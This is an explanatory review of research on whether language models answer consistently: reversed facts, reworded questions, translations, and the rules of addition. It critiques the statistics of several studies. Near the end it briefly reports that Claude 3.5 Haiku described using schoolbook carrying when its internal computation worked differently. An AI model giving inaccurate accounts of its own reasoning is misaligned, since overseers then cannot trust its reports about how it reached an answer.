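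After ordinary fine-tuning on name-first facts about fictitious celebrities, a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters could never produce the name from the description. Adding reversed text to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy to 90% if names stayed whole, and to 99% if the text was cut into random chunks before reversal. Reversing word by word barely helped, probably because the model then learned the names backwards. Recovering a description from a name was harder, and only reversing random chunks helped much, raising accuracy from 4% to 70%.

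Training on reversed text helps a model answer only questions that match the predictions it practiced. In another experiment, Golovneva and colleagues used invented biographies that each began with the person's name. After reversed training, a model could give the full name 99% of the time when given all six details in the biography, but never when given only the date of birth. The name comes after all the other details in the reversed text, so the model had learned to predict it from all of them together.

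In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) got similar gains without writing anything backwards. They hid random parts of each text, put the result in the prompt, and trained the model to write out the full version. Sometimes the hidden part is the name, and the model has to work it out from the description. For name-first facts, this raised Llama 8B's score on reversed questions from 0% to 95%. Training on extra paraphrases in the original order greatly improved its answers to forward questions but left the reversed score at 0.4%. On real news events from 2025, masking raised the reversed score from 28% to 93%.

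Pan and colleagues also tried reversed text with names kept whole. Llama 8B reached 12.5% on the name-first celebrities, far below the 90% that Golovneva and colleagues report for a similar model. The benefit of reversed text evidently depends on details of the training or the test.

Diffusion language models can fill in hidden words in any order, so they should avoid the reversal curse. One of them, LLaDA, scored 91% in Pan and colleagues' tests on reversed questions about the name-first celebrities, without any special treatment. But *DiffER*, by He, Wei and colleagues, still found the curse in diffusion models. The paper attributes it partly to masking that breaks names into fragments, and partly to training data in which one order is more common than the other.

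### One stored fact or two?

Each of these remedies gives the model practice at predicting A from B. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) asked what this practice changes inside the network. The model might store the fact once and use that record in either direction, or it might store a second record for the reversed question.

They compared the masked training of BERT, an early Google model that reads a text in both directions and fills in hidden words, with Pan and colleagues' masked fine-tuning, applied to Google's Gemma-3 4B. For the simplest dataset, of three-symbol facts, they trained small networks from scratch. Most facts appeared in both directions during training, but the test facts appeared only as "A > B". They tested whether the model could produce A, which they call the source, when given B and the inverse relation.

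| Dataset | BERT-style masking | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, with the source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-symbol facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-word training scored near zero on all of these datasets. For the last column, Coda-Forno and colleagues kept everything else the same but never hid the source, so the model never had to work it out from the rest of the fact. The model then failed completely. Therefore, neither reading in both directions nor seeing thousands of other facts reversed was enough.

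A model could have learned only that two names go together. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models on facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then asked what glon are more dangerous than. A model that had learned only the association would answer "femp". The models never did, so they had learned the direction of the relation.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for a shared record in two ways. For 20 facts, they recorded the network's internal state at the point where it fills in the missing item, once for the fact and once for its reverse. If both directions used the same record, these two states should be closer together than the states for unrelated facts. The two states were far apart under both kinds of training.

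Two distant states could still be connected by a fixed operation that reverses any fact. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the state for each reversed fact from the state for the original, and did the same for pairs of different facts. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds of difference. With masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. With BERT-style masking, it mostly confused a fact and its reverse with two facts about the same source. Both results would be expected if the network stores each direction separately.

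Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier could only detect linear patterns, so a more complicated operation might still connect the two directions. The distances are also hard to interpret. One state has to lead to the output B and the other to the output A, so the two would probably differ somewhat even if both drew on a single record.

If the finding holds, researchers can repair a model's answers without giving it a unified representation of the fact. The repaired model passes the reversal check because it has in effect learned the fact twice, just as a model can give matching answers in two languages after learning each separately. Whether this matters depends on the purpose, and it makes no difference to someone who only wants to know who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Coda-Forno and colleagues allow that the BERT-style model could count as generalising if it is judged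 by its behaviour, and that the rest is a question of implementation.

The difference should show when a fact changes. Berglund and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers edited facts inside a model and found that an edit in one direction did not carry over to the other. Editing a fact in one direction and then asking about it in the other is a harder check than asking about it twice. A similar check on a weather emulator would be to correct its temperatures and see whether its winds improve.

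Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the curse to a model's failure to bind together its representations of one concept. They report that a model designed to connect these representations directly overcomes the curse without reversed data or masking. If this explanation is right, their design should do better than masking when a fact changes.

### How much of the failure remains

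In newer models the gap is much smaller for facts that many people have written about. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could complete each fact in its original context, then asked about it in both directions. Without reasoning, all but one of the models did worse in reverse. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the article's order, and 74% when the question reversed it. With reasoning, GPT-5's gap fell from 9 points to 2.

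Like the questions about celebrities' parents, this is indirect evidence, because other pages may state the same facts in the opposite order. That may be why the gap is so small. Golovneva and colleagues point out that common facts usually appear in both orders in a large body of text, while a rare fact may appear only once.

Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in their multiple-choice version. They infer that the models know the connection in both directions but fail to recall it. The objection to Lin and colleagues' conclusion applies here too, because the answer options put the missing name in the prompt.

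Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, did find some asymmetry in multiple-choice questions with up to ten answers. They tested 18 open models, with reasoning off, on 1,272 facts in both directions. Twelve models were significantly better in the usual direction, from subject to object, and one was significantly better in reverse. The largest gap was about 7 points. For Qwen3.6-27B, the most accurate of the 18, the gap was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

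Models still fail on facts that appear in only one order in their training data. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the original celebrity data. Without reasoning, the model failed on reversed questions even with 16 tries at each. After they trained it to reason about what it had learned, it answered some correctly. When asked to name a record-breaking free-diver, it recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist and many others, and rejected each because the description didn't fit.

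This method uses only the direction the model already knows. It also works best when there are few candidates. The dataset has 120 names, and Chaudhry and colleagues had to train the model to produce them at random before it could generate them as candidates. Even so, its accuracy on a single try was low, and well below its accuracy with the data in its prompt, partly because it often misjudged whether a description matched. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in reasoning about real facts. Reasoning helps models recall even simple facts, but when they make up facts along the way, the final answer is more likely to be false.

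Calderon and colleagues tested their models without search tools. A model that can search can also get around the problem by finding a page that says "A is B". The page becomes part of its prompt, and even the smallest GPT-3 could reverse a statement in its prompt. Search should remove most of the remaining failures if searching for B finds the page and the model doesn't answer from memory instead.

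## Does rewording a question change a model's answer?

Rewording a question, unlike reversing it, leaves the right answer unchanged, so conflicting answers reveal an error as long as the two wordings mean the same thing. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this kind in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They compiled 328 sentences with blanks, covering 38 types of fact in about nine wordings each. One pair was "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", where the answer is the American channel Showtime. With the standard wording, Google's BERT-large filled in the right answer for 48.1% of the facts. It was right in at least one wording for 65.7% of them and in every wording for 29.5%, so estimates of its factual knowledge depend on how many wordings it must get right.

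### Making the paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues ran a similar test on 13 chat models: four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini), two Llama models from Meta and seven Qwen models from Alibaba. They used two benchmarks of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two of math problems, GSM8K (school-level) and the harder MATH-500.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, each time using one hint on how to vary the wording, such as reordering the clauses, using synonyms, or sounding formal or casual. Faghih and colleagues threw out any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original, and a smaller model checked that the two implied each other. On GSM8K, about eight paraphrases per question passed these checks. The 13 models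 answered every version at temperature zero to keep random variation low.

Original accuracy is the ordinary benchmark score. Majority-vote accuracy uses the result the model gets most often across the wordings of each question. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which this majority result differs from the result on the original wording. Faghih and colleagues also report how many questions a model gets right in at least one paraphrase and how many it gets right in all of them (joint accuracy).

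Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within 5 percentage points of the original score, and never more than 7.3 points away. Results on individual questions changed much more. The mismatch rate reached 23%, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets produced conflicting results. These peaks come from small Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

### One model on four benchmarks

GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, was steadier than that, but its scores still concealed a good deal of change.

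| GPT-4.1 (% of questions) | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the original wording | 38.3 | 76.3 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Right on average across wordings | 37.4 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Right by majority vote | 38.4 | 75.1 | 93.6 | 90.9 |
| Mismatch between original and majority | 13.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Right in at least one paraphrase | 49.2 | 85.7 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
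| Right in every paraphrase | 25.0 | 58.5 | 70.0 or 87.2 | 84.6 or 88.1 |

On SimpleQA, the original wording and the majority vote gave almost the same accuracy. But GPT-4.1 got roughly 400 questions right in the original wording, and by majority vote it did not get about 45 of those right, while it got about 46 others right. On another 5% of questions, its usual result changed between a wrong answer and no answer, which also counts towards the mismatch rate.

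GPT-4.1 answered a quarter of the SimpleQA questions correctly in every paraphrase. If its errors were independent across paraphrases, five wordings would be enough to bring that share below 1%. The model therefore has some correct answers that it gives however the question is worded, and about as many that it gives only for some wordings.

The bottom row has two figures for each mathematics benchmark because the paper's tables report different values. The two GSM8K figures are so far apart that joint accuracy is clear only on the factual benchmarks.

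Stronger models' answers generally changed less when questions were reworded. On TruthfulQA, joint accuracy was 29.8% for GPT-3.5 and 58.5% for GPT-4.1. Reasoning raised Qwen-3 32B's joint accuracy on that benchmark from 44.1% to 69.8%. On SimpleQA, however, reasoning raised the same model's mismatch rate from 15.0% to 20.5%.

Some of this change could be noise, even at temperature zero. In a follow-up, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models seven wordings of each question and had them answer each wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, so its correctness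 had little room to vary. Wording therefore has an effect beyond noise, but comparing an original answer with a majority vote will always pick up some noise too.

### Could memorised test questions explain it?

Benchmark questions are public, so a model may have seen them in training along with their answers. If it had memorised the published wording, it should lose correct answers when the questions are reworded and gain few new ones. GPT-4.1 gained and lost almost equal numbers of correct answers on SimpleQA, and all 13 models gained some correct answers and lost others on TruthfulQA. Faghih and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

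Average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3 to 6 points for all 13 models when the questions were paraphrased. Memorisation could be part of the reason, but paraphrases that accidentally changed the problem would also cause a consistent drop.

Five human raters judged about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic filter on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K. Joint accuracy is very sensitive to faulty paraphrases, because one is enough to make a model fail a question. If every disagreement on GSM8K marked a faulty paraphrase, and faults were spread at random, a question with eight paraphrases would have a 47% chance of including at least one. Faulty paraphrases are much less likely to change a majority vote. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on GSM8K was 4.3 points below its original score, but its majority-vote accuracy was only 0.4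 points below.

Faghih and colleagues then repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter, in which GPT-5 also had to accept each paraphrase. This raised agreement with the human raters to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 12.7% for GPT-3.5. Faulty paraphrases thus seem to account for much of the stronger models' apparent instability on this benchmark and almost none of GPT-3.5's, so checking paraphrases carefully matters more when testing stronger models.

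### Right once and right always

The gap between getting a question right once and getting it right always matters in practice, because some users can try again and others can't. Let A be the share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly. If someone asks the question in k randomly chosen wordings, then

P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ,  P(all right) = Aᵏ.

Researchers can measure the share of benchmark questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording and the share it answers correctly in every wording. These scores can differ widely between models with the same average accuracy. Suppose one model answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, while another answers every question correctly in half of its possible wordings. Both have an average accuracy of 50%. If each question is tested in five wordings picked at random, the first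 model scores 50% on both measures. The second would be expected to get at least one wording right on about 97% of questions and all five right on about 3%.

Real models differ in the same way, though less starkly. In the follow-up, Faghih and colleagues looked at 118 pairs of models whose average accuracies were within 2 points. In 53% of the pairs, one model was more likely to get at least one of five attempts right, while the other was more likely to get all five right. On a benchmark of software tool use, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when all five attempts had to succeed, but 6.8 points behind when one success was enough. Someone who could recognise a failed attempt and rephrase the request would do better with the smaller model.

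In their first study, Faghih and colleagues take a right answer in at least one wording as evidence of "latent" knowledge, which the model has but often fails to retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model writes its own answer, because a question about a city, for example, has thousands of possible answers. But a model may have narrowed the answer to a few candidates without knowing which is right. If it chose at random among three plausible dates each time, it would hit the right one at least once in eight wordings 96% of the time. The figure for "at least one" is therefore better read as an upper limit on what a model knows.

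They also tried to recover some of this knowledge by having models write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more right answers. GPT-4.1 rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in wrong answers. That gain of 2.4 points is a small part of the 11-point gap between its original score and its score when a question counts as right if the model answers at least one wording correctly. For weaker models, the gain came mostly from attempting more questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its answers were less reliable than before. GPT-4o's right answers fell from 20.9% to 18.4%.

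### Newer and more specialised models

Neither study tests the strongest models of late 2026. Stability improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, so those models would probably give more consistent answers on the same four benchmarks. They would probably also make few errors on the two mathematics benchmarks, leaving little room for rewording to change which questions they get wrong. Their answers might still vary on harder questions, since GPT-5.1's results on questions about a scientific simulator varied even without rewording.

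*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports tests of four specialised systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed between 8% and 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy. A hospital that compared the systems only by accuracy would not learn that a diagnosis might depend on how a doctor phrased the question.

### Agreement across wordings as a test of understanding

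Faghih and colleagues are mainly concerned with reliability. *From Form(s) to Meaning*, by Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, treats agreement across wordings and languages as a measure of understanding in its own right. They start from the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different senses but both refer to Venus. Only someone who knows this can be relied on to give the same facts about Venus under either name.

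Ohmer and colleagues combine this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of language lies in its effect on the world. On their account, understanding language includes understanding how it relates to the world, so understanding should lead to the same answers when different words refer to the same thing. A language model learns from text without direct access to the world. If it still gives the same answers when the expressions change, it may have linked them to a common meaning. Ohmer and colleagues call this agreement "multisense consistency".

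A model might fail a consistency check only because it doesn't recognise two expressions as equivalent. To address this objection, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write the alternatives itself. It answered a question in English, paraphrased the question or translated it into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, and then answered the new version. They also asked the English question twice to measure how much the answers varied when the wording stayed the same.

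When GPT-3.5 answered a simple factual question twice with the same wording, its answers agreed 92.8% of the time, averaged over seven tasks. Agreement was 86.0% when the second question was a paraphrase, and between 76.2% (Swedish) and 81.7% (German) when it was a translation. Paraphrased questions about Olympic downhill medallists had the lowest agreement, at 61.5%, compared with 88.9% when the wording stayed the same. When asked who won the women's bronze in 1988, the model named Brigitte Oertli for one wording and Karin Dedler for the other.

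Two further results suggest that GPT-3.5's abilities depended on the language it was using. When the numbers in sums were spelled out in words, it solved 99.4% in English but only 45.2% in German, even though it had translated 99.6% of the number pairs correctly. It also tended to do better on questions about a country's writers and companies when asked in that country's language. For Dutch writers, its accuracy in Dutch was almost 4 points above its average across the five languages. If it had stored these facts independently of language, the language of the question should have made no difference.

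The widest gap between a paraphrase and a repeated question is less convincing. On a benchmark that asks whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, agreement was 56.3% after paraphrasing and 96.0% when the question was repeated. But GPT-3.5 had paraphrased the instructions as well as the sentences, and replaced "entails" with "supports", which is a looser relation. Some of the conflicting answers may have been reasonable responses to a different task. When Ohmer and colleagues paraphrased only the sentences, agreement was 86.7%. Having a model write its own paraphrases does not solve the problem of faulty ones, because a model that writes a loose paraphrase does not necessarily treat the two versions as equivalent.

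Ohmer and colleagues accept that their test mainly provides negative evidence, since a model could pass by mastering each wording separately.

Later studies show that the effect of language is hard to separate from the effect of wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes multiple-choice tests, in English and Spanish, of four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. The gap between the two languages narrowed when the scoring allowed for paraphrases of the answer options, so phrasing accounted for part of what looked like weaker knowledge in one language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' positions on a political questionnaire shifted with the language, but that rewording the questionnaire changed the size of some shifts and reversed others. Those shifts are not necessarily errors, because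 political opinions have no answer key.

### Adding a sentence instead of changing the question

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, avoid faulty paraphrases by leaving the question as it is. They put a sentence on the same topic in front of it, chosen to have no bearing on the answer. For example, a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace might follow a remark that many tourists visited an ancient castle at the weekend. If the model's answers stay the same, Wu and colleagues count them as more credible. Their score, which they call cross-contextual consistency, is

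C3 = 1 − D(P, P′),

where P is the distribution of the model's answers to the question alone, P′ is the distribution with various sentences added, and D is a distance between the two on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated each distribution from 30 answers.

Wu and colleagues' score does not use the right answers, so they could test whether it predicted which of a model's answers were right. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer would score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. Averaged over 16 models, this was 92% for simple arithmetic problems and 82% for SimpleQA. Agreement between paraphrases predicted correctness somewhat less well, at 84% and 77%, which the researchers attribute partly to changes of meaning. The models' stated confidence was almost useless, at 53% and 49%.

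Steadiness is thus a useful sign that an answer is right, but models gave the same wrong answer to some questions whatever the context. One weakness of the definition is that a model guessing at random would score close to 1, because its spread of answers would be nearly the same with and without the added sentence.

Wu and colleagues also identify questions that models usually get right but answer unsteadily, especially in the programming benchmark HumanEval. They suggest that models may have memorised these questions. That explanation needs caution, because the gains Faghih and colleagues found after rewording show that answers can be unsteady for other reasons too.

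Wu and colleagues compared 26 models by release date on one benchmark, a set of high-school statistics questions. They found that newer models tended to give more consistent answers, and they describe these models as more credible. But the consistency score was a poor guide to correctness on this benchmark, at only 60%, so the trend is weak evidence that newer models' answers are more trustworthy.

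## Do models follow the rules of arithmetic and logic?

Rewording a question in ordinary language can accidentally change its meaning. Arithmetic and logic reduce that risk because fixed rules determine which questions have the same answer. For example, 58 + 67 and 67 + 58 have the same sum, and writing the digits with different symbols doesn't change it. A model that has learned how to add should also be at least as accurate on short addition problems as on long ones.

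Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested all three expectations. They generated 100,000 addition problems using numbers up to 20 digits long, and included every problem in both orders. The best models were very accurate on ordinary sums, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet getting 99.8% right and DeepSeek-V3 98.9%. But the models fell short of all three expectations, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns and have not learned the rule. Whether that conclusion holds depends on how a model that knew the rule but made occasional mistakes would have done on the same tests.

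### Swapping the two numbers

Addition is commutative, meaning that A + B equals B + A. If a model gets 98% of sums right and its errors are random, it will get one order right and the other wrong in about 4% of pairs (2 × 0.98 × 0.02), even if the order of the numbers has no effect on its answers. Evidence that the model lacks the rule would have to show a higher rate of mismatches, or a pattern in which order it gets wrong.

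Yan and colleagues report violations of commutativity in about 20% of pairs. This figure is an average for three small open models at temperature zero, and all three often add incorrectly. If a model has accuracy p and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets A + B right and B + A wrong is p(1 − p).

| Model | Accuracy | Violations expected by chance | Violations reported |
|---|---|---|---|
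| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 43.3% | 24.6% | 26.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 33.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |

The reported rates are at most two percentage points above the rate expected if errors were independent. If the count also includes pairs with B + A right and A + B wrong, as one passage in the paper suggests, the expected rate doubles and the reported rates fall below it. The comparison is rough, because the accuracy figures come from runs at a higher temperature and accuracy varies with the length of the numbers. Still, the 20% figure is not evidence that the order of the numbers affects whether these models answer correctly.

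In the same study, Yan and colleagues got better evidence by running each problem ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and counting the pairs that a model got right all ten times in one order and wrong all ten times in the other. If the model had the same chance of success in both orders, this would happen to at most two pairs in a million. It happened to 1,771 of 50,000 pairs with Llama3.3-70B, 151 with Qwen2.5-7B and 25 with Qwen2.5-72B. So for a small share of sums, order makes a difference that chance can't explain.

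Yan and colleagues point out that larger Llama models sometimes broke the rule more often than smaller ones, and doubt that larger models understand arithmetic better. But a pair counts as a violation only if the model reliably gets one of the two orders right. Llama3-8B gets a third of the sums right overall, so it has few reliable successes to contradict, and just one of its pairs met the ten-out-of-ten standard. A very weak model can score well on this check for the same reason as a model that always says yes.

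Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, adds numbers differently depending on their order, in ways that random slips would not produce. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) gave it 1,000 sums for every combination of lengths from one to eight digits. It was more accurate when the longer number came first, and this advantage grew as the numbers got longer. They also traced which parts of the network contributed to the answer, and found that adding a long number and a one-digit number used partly different parts depending on which came first.

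### Letters in place of digits

For their second test, Yan and colleagues replaced the ten digits with letters. In one version, u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for 0 to 9, so that 1996 + 126 = 2122 becomes dcce + dae = adaa. The prompt describes the system, lists the sum of every pair of letters, explains how to carry, and gives two worked examples.

Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 93.4% to 9.6% for GPT-4o and from 98.9% to 16.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, still got 56.0% right. Of these four models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits the claim in the paper's summary that accuracy drops to 7.5% or less.

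Adding in letters involves much more than addition, although someone who can add should be able to do it slowly with the table at hand. For 20-digit numbers, a model has to look up about 20 pairs, carry in the new code, and keep the columns lined up, even though a string like "dcce" may reach it in chunks of several letters. Small error rates compound over so many steps, so a model that handled each column correctly 90% of the time would get 73% of three-digit sums right and 12% of 20-digit ones. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in letters also fell steeply with length. On numbers of up to three digits, it was 55% in one of the paper's tables and 29% in another, and on the longest numbers it was below 1% in both.

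*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) made the code easier. It used numbers of three to five digits, put a space between symbols, and gave the model a dictionary from digits to symbols, so that the model could translate the sum into ordinary digits, add, and leave the answer in digits. With meaningless strings of letters as symbols, DeepSeek-V3 got 100% right and GPT-4o 94%. Most of the collapse that Yan and colleagues found therefore seems to come from carrying out a long calculation in an unfamiliar code, which a model may fail at even if it can add.

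De Leeuw and colleagues then kept the sums the same and changed only the symbols. In the hardest version, the symbols were words that together made up a question. One prompt used "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" to stand for 34825 + 6071 =. GPT-4o always recognised that it had to add, but its accuracy fell from 94% to 40%. DeepSeek-V3 fell to 88%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 100% to 94% because it sometimes answered the question about the words. (The paper gives DeepSeek-R1 exactly the same accuracy as GPT-4o on four of the five kinds of symbols, so one of those two sets of figures may be a copying error.)

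This is a better test of invariance than the letter code because the length of the sum and the amount of translation are the same in every version. It shows that a symbol's everyday meaning can disturb a calculation it should not affect. However, the test used only five different sums, each repeated ten times.

Training didn't carry over from one notation to the other. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on sums written in digits, its accuracy on them rose from 83.0% to 97.2%, but its accuracy on sums written in letters fell from 0.6% to zero. When they fine-tuned it on letters instead, it got 30.7% right in letters and none in digits. It had probably started to write every answer in letters, since it is very unlikely to have forgotten how to add small numbers. Practice at writing out long reasoning helped more. A version of Llama-70B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got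 27.2% right in letters, compared with 4.0% for an ordinary Llama3.3-70B.

Yan and colleagues also put the rules of long addition, with worked examples, in the prompt for ordinary sums. Another model then judged whether the model had carried digits correctly. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 74% to an average of 45% across three versions of the prompt. Yan and colleagues see this as further evidence that the models can't use a rule even when the prompt states it. But the instructions also made the model write out every column of a long sum, which gave it more steps in which to make a mistake.

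### Adding hundred-digit numbers

In their third test, on number length, many models did worse with four to six digits than with eight to ten, which is strange if they apply the same procedure at every length. The effect varies in strength. Qwen2.5-7B, the only model for which the paper lists accuracy at each length, fell from 99.6% at two digits to 79.2% at nine. It stayed at about 79% up to thirteen digits, then fell to between 50% and 60% at the longest lengths.

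In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) tested models on much longer sums and examined their errors. They gave each model, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits, with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." By then, models from Google and OpenAI had won medals in international mathematics competitions. Without a calculator, every model tested got worse as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

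Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One is misalignment, or adding digits from the wrong columns. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would happen by chance about once in 50,000 random answers. Most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were misalignments.

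Except in GPT-5, the shift nearly always went in the same direction, as if the first number were longer than it was. Bie and colleagues suggest this is because people usually write the longer number first. The same habit could explain why Gemma-2-2b adds better when the longer number comes first. The shift would also make models systematically violate commutativity, since shifting the first number after a swap gives a different wrong answer (1,790,115 in the example).

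Misalignment also depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens, the short chunks of characters in which it reads text. GPT-5's tokens hold up to three digits, so a 12-digit number fills four tokens exactly, while a 13-digit number leaves one digit over. GPT-5 was more accurate at lengths divisible by three. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also read digits in threes, misaligned a number, they most often shifted it by three places. The Gemini models, which read digits one at a time, usually shifted it by one. The models that read single digits misaligned numbers more often overall, so smaller tokens are not necessarily better. Because tokens affect accuracy at different lengths, uneven accuracy across lengths is weak evidence that a model has memorised some sums and not others.

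The other common mistake is carrying a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or failing to carry it when the column adds up to 10. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were of this kind. Schoolchildren work from right to left and know about each carry before they need it, but a model writes its answer from left to right. The first digit of 49,999 + 50,000 is 9, but the first digit of 49,999 + 50,001 is 1, because a carry runs through every column. A model that writes the answer straight away must therefore work out the carries before it writes the first digit.

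About one column in five is borderline. If a model gets each of them wrong with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting a sum with n borderline columns right is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A 75-digit sum typically has 15 borderline columns. A 1% error rate on each gives an 86% chance of a correct answer, and a 5% rate gives 46%. Bie and colleagues tested this formula on sums with exactly 15 borderline columns. They set the error rate per column to match each language model's overall error rate, then checked whether the formula also predicted where the first wrong carry would occur. The prediction was very close for Gemma 3 27B and roughly right for most of the others, although several were less likely to fail at the last borderline column than the formula predicts.

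This pattern is hard to explain by memorisation, because almost no 75-digit sum can have appeared in the training data. It looks more like a general method with one unreliable step. A model that gets over half of its 75-digit sums wrong may still handle each difficult carry correctly 95% of the time. Bie and colleagues rightly compare such a model with a pocket calculator, for which p is zero, and by that standard it is not a good adder. But a model can follow a nearly correct procedure and still have low accuracy on long sums.

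When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short program to do the sum, and its accuracy was close to 100% at all lengths. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the program or miscopied the result. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and later ones may be able to do longer sums without running code.

### One procedure or many shortcuts?

Answers alone can't show whether a model has a single method of addition, so researchers have looked inside networks as they do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models on short problems such as 226 − 68, where each number is a single token. They replaced the activity of one part of the network with that part's activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were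 enough for nearly all correct answers.

Nikankin and colleagues could describe 91% of these neurons by simple numerical patterns. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when a number falls in a certain range or when the result leaves a certain remainder. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern, and the model gives the answer that ends up most probable. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and distinguish it from both an algorithm and a memorised table.

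Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. A model's ability to recite a rule, or its report of having used it, is therefore poor evidence that it follows the rule.

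*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025), by a different Yan, finds a more orderly process. It used simple classifiers to read parts of the calculation from each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model first represented the structure of the problem. Carries became readable with almost perfect accuracy by about layer 19, and the correct answer became the model's top choice only between layers 23 and 31. Yan takes this sequence as evidence that the model computes the answer rather than remembering it. The sequence doesn't look much like long addition, though, because the whole sum became readable at about the same layer as the carries, and its separate digits only later. Someone adding in columns finds the digits first. Classifiers may also detect carries that the model never uses.

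Networks may use shortcuts because they are easier to learn. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch to add four numbers below 1,000. The networks learned the leading digit of the answer first and the last digit last, the reverse of the order people use. The leading digit is easy to guess roughly, because large numbers have large sums. The last digit is harder to guess, because knowing that one number ends in 7 doesn't help predict the last digit of the total. Networks that wrote the answer backwards, starting with the last digit, still learned the leading digit first. Using larger networks, a pretrained model with a billion parameters, or training on written-out steps didn't produce the human order either.

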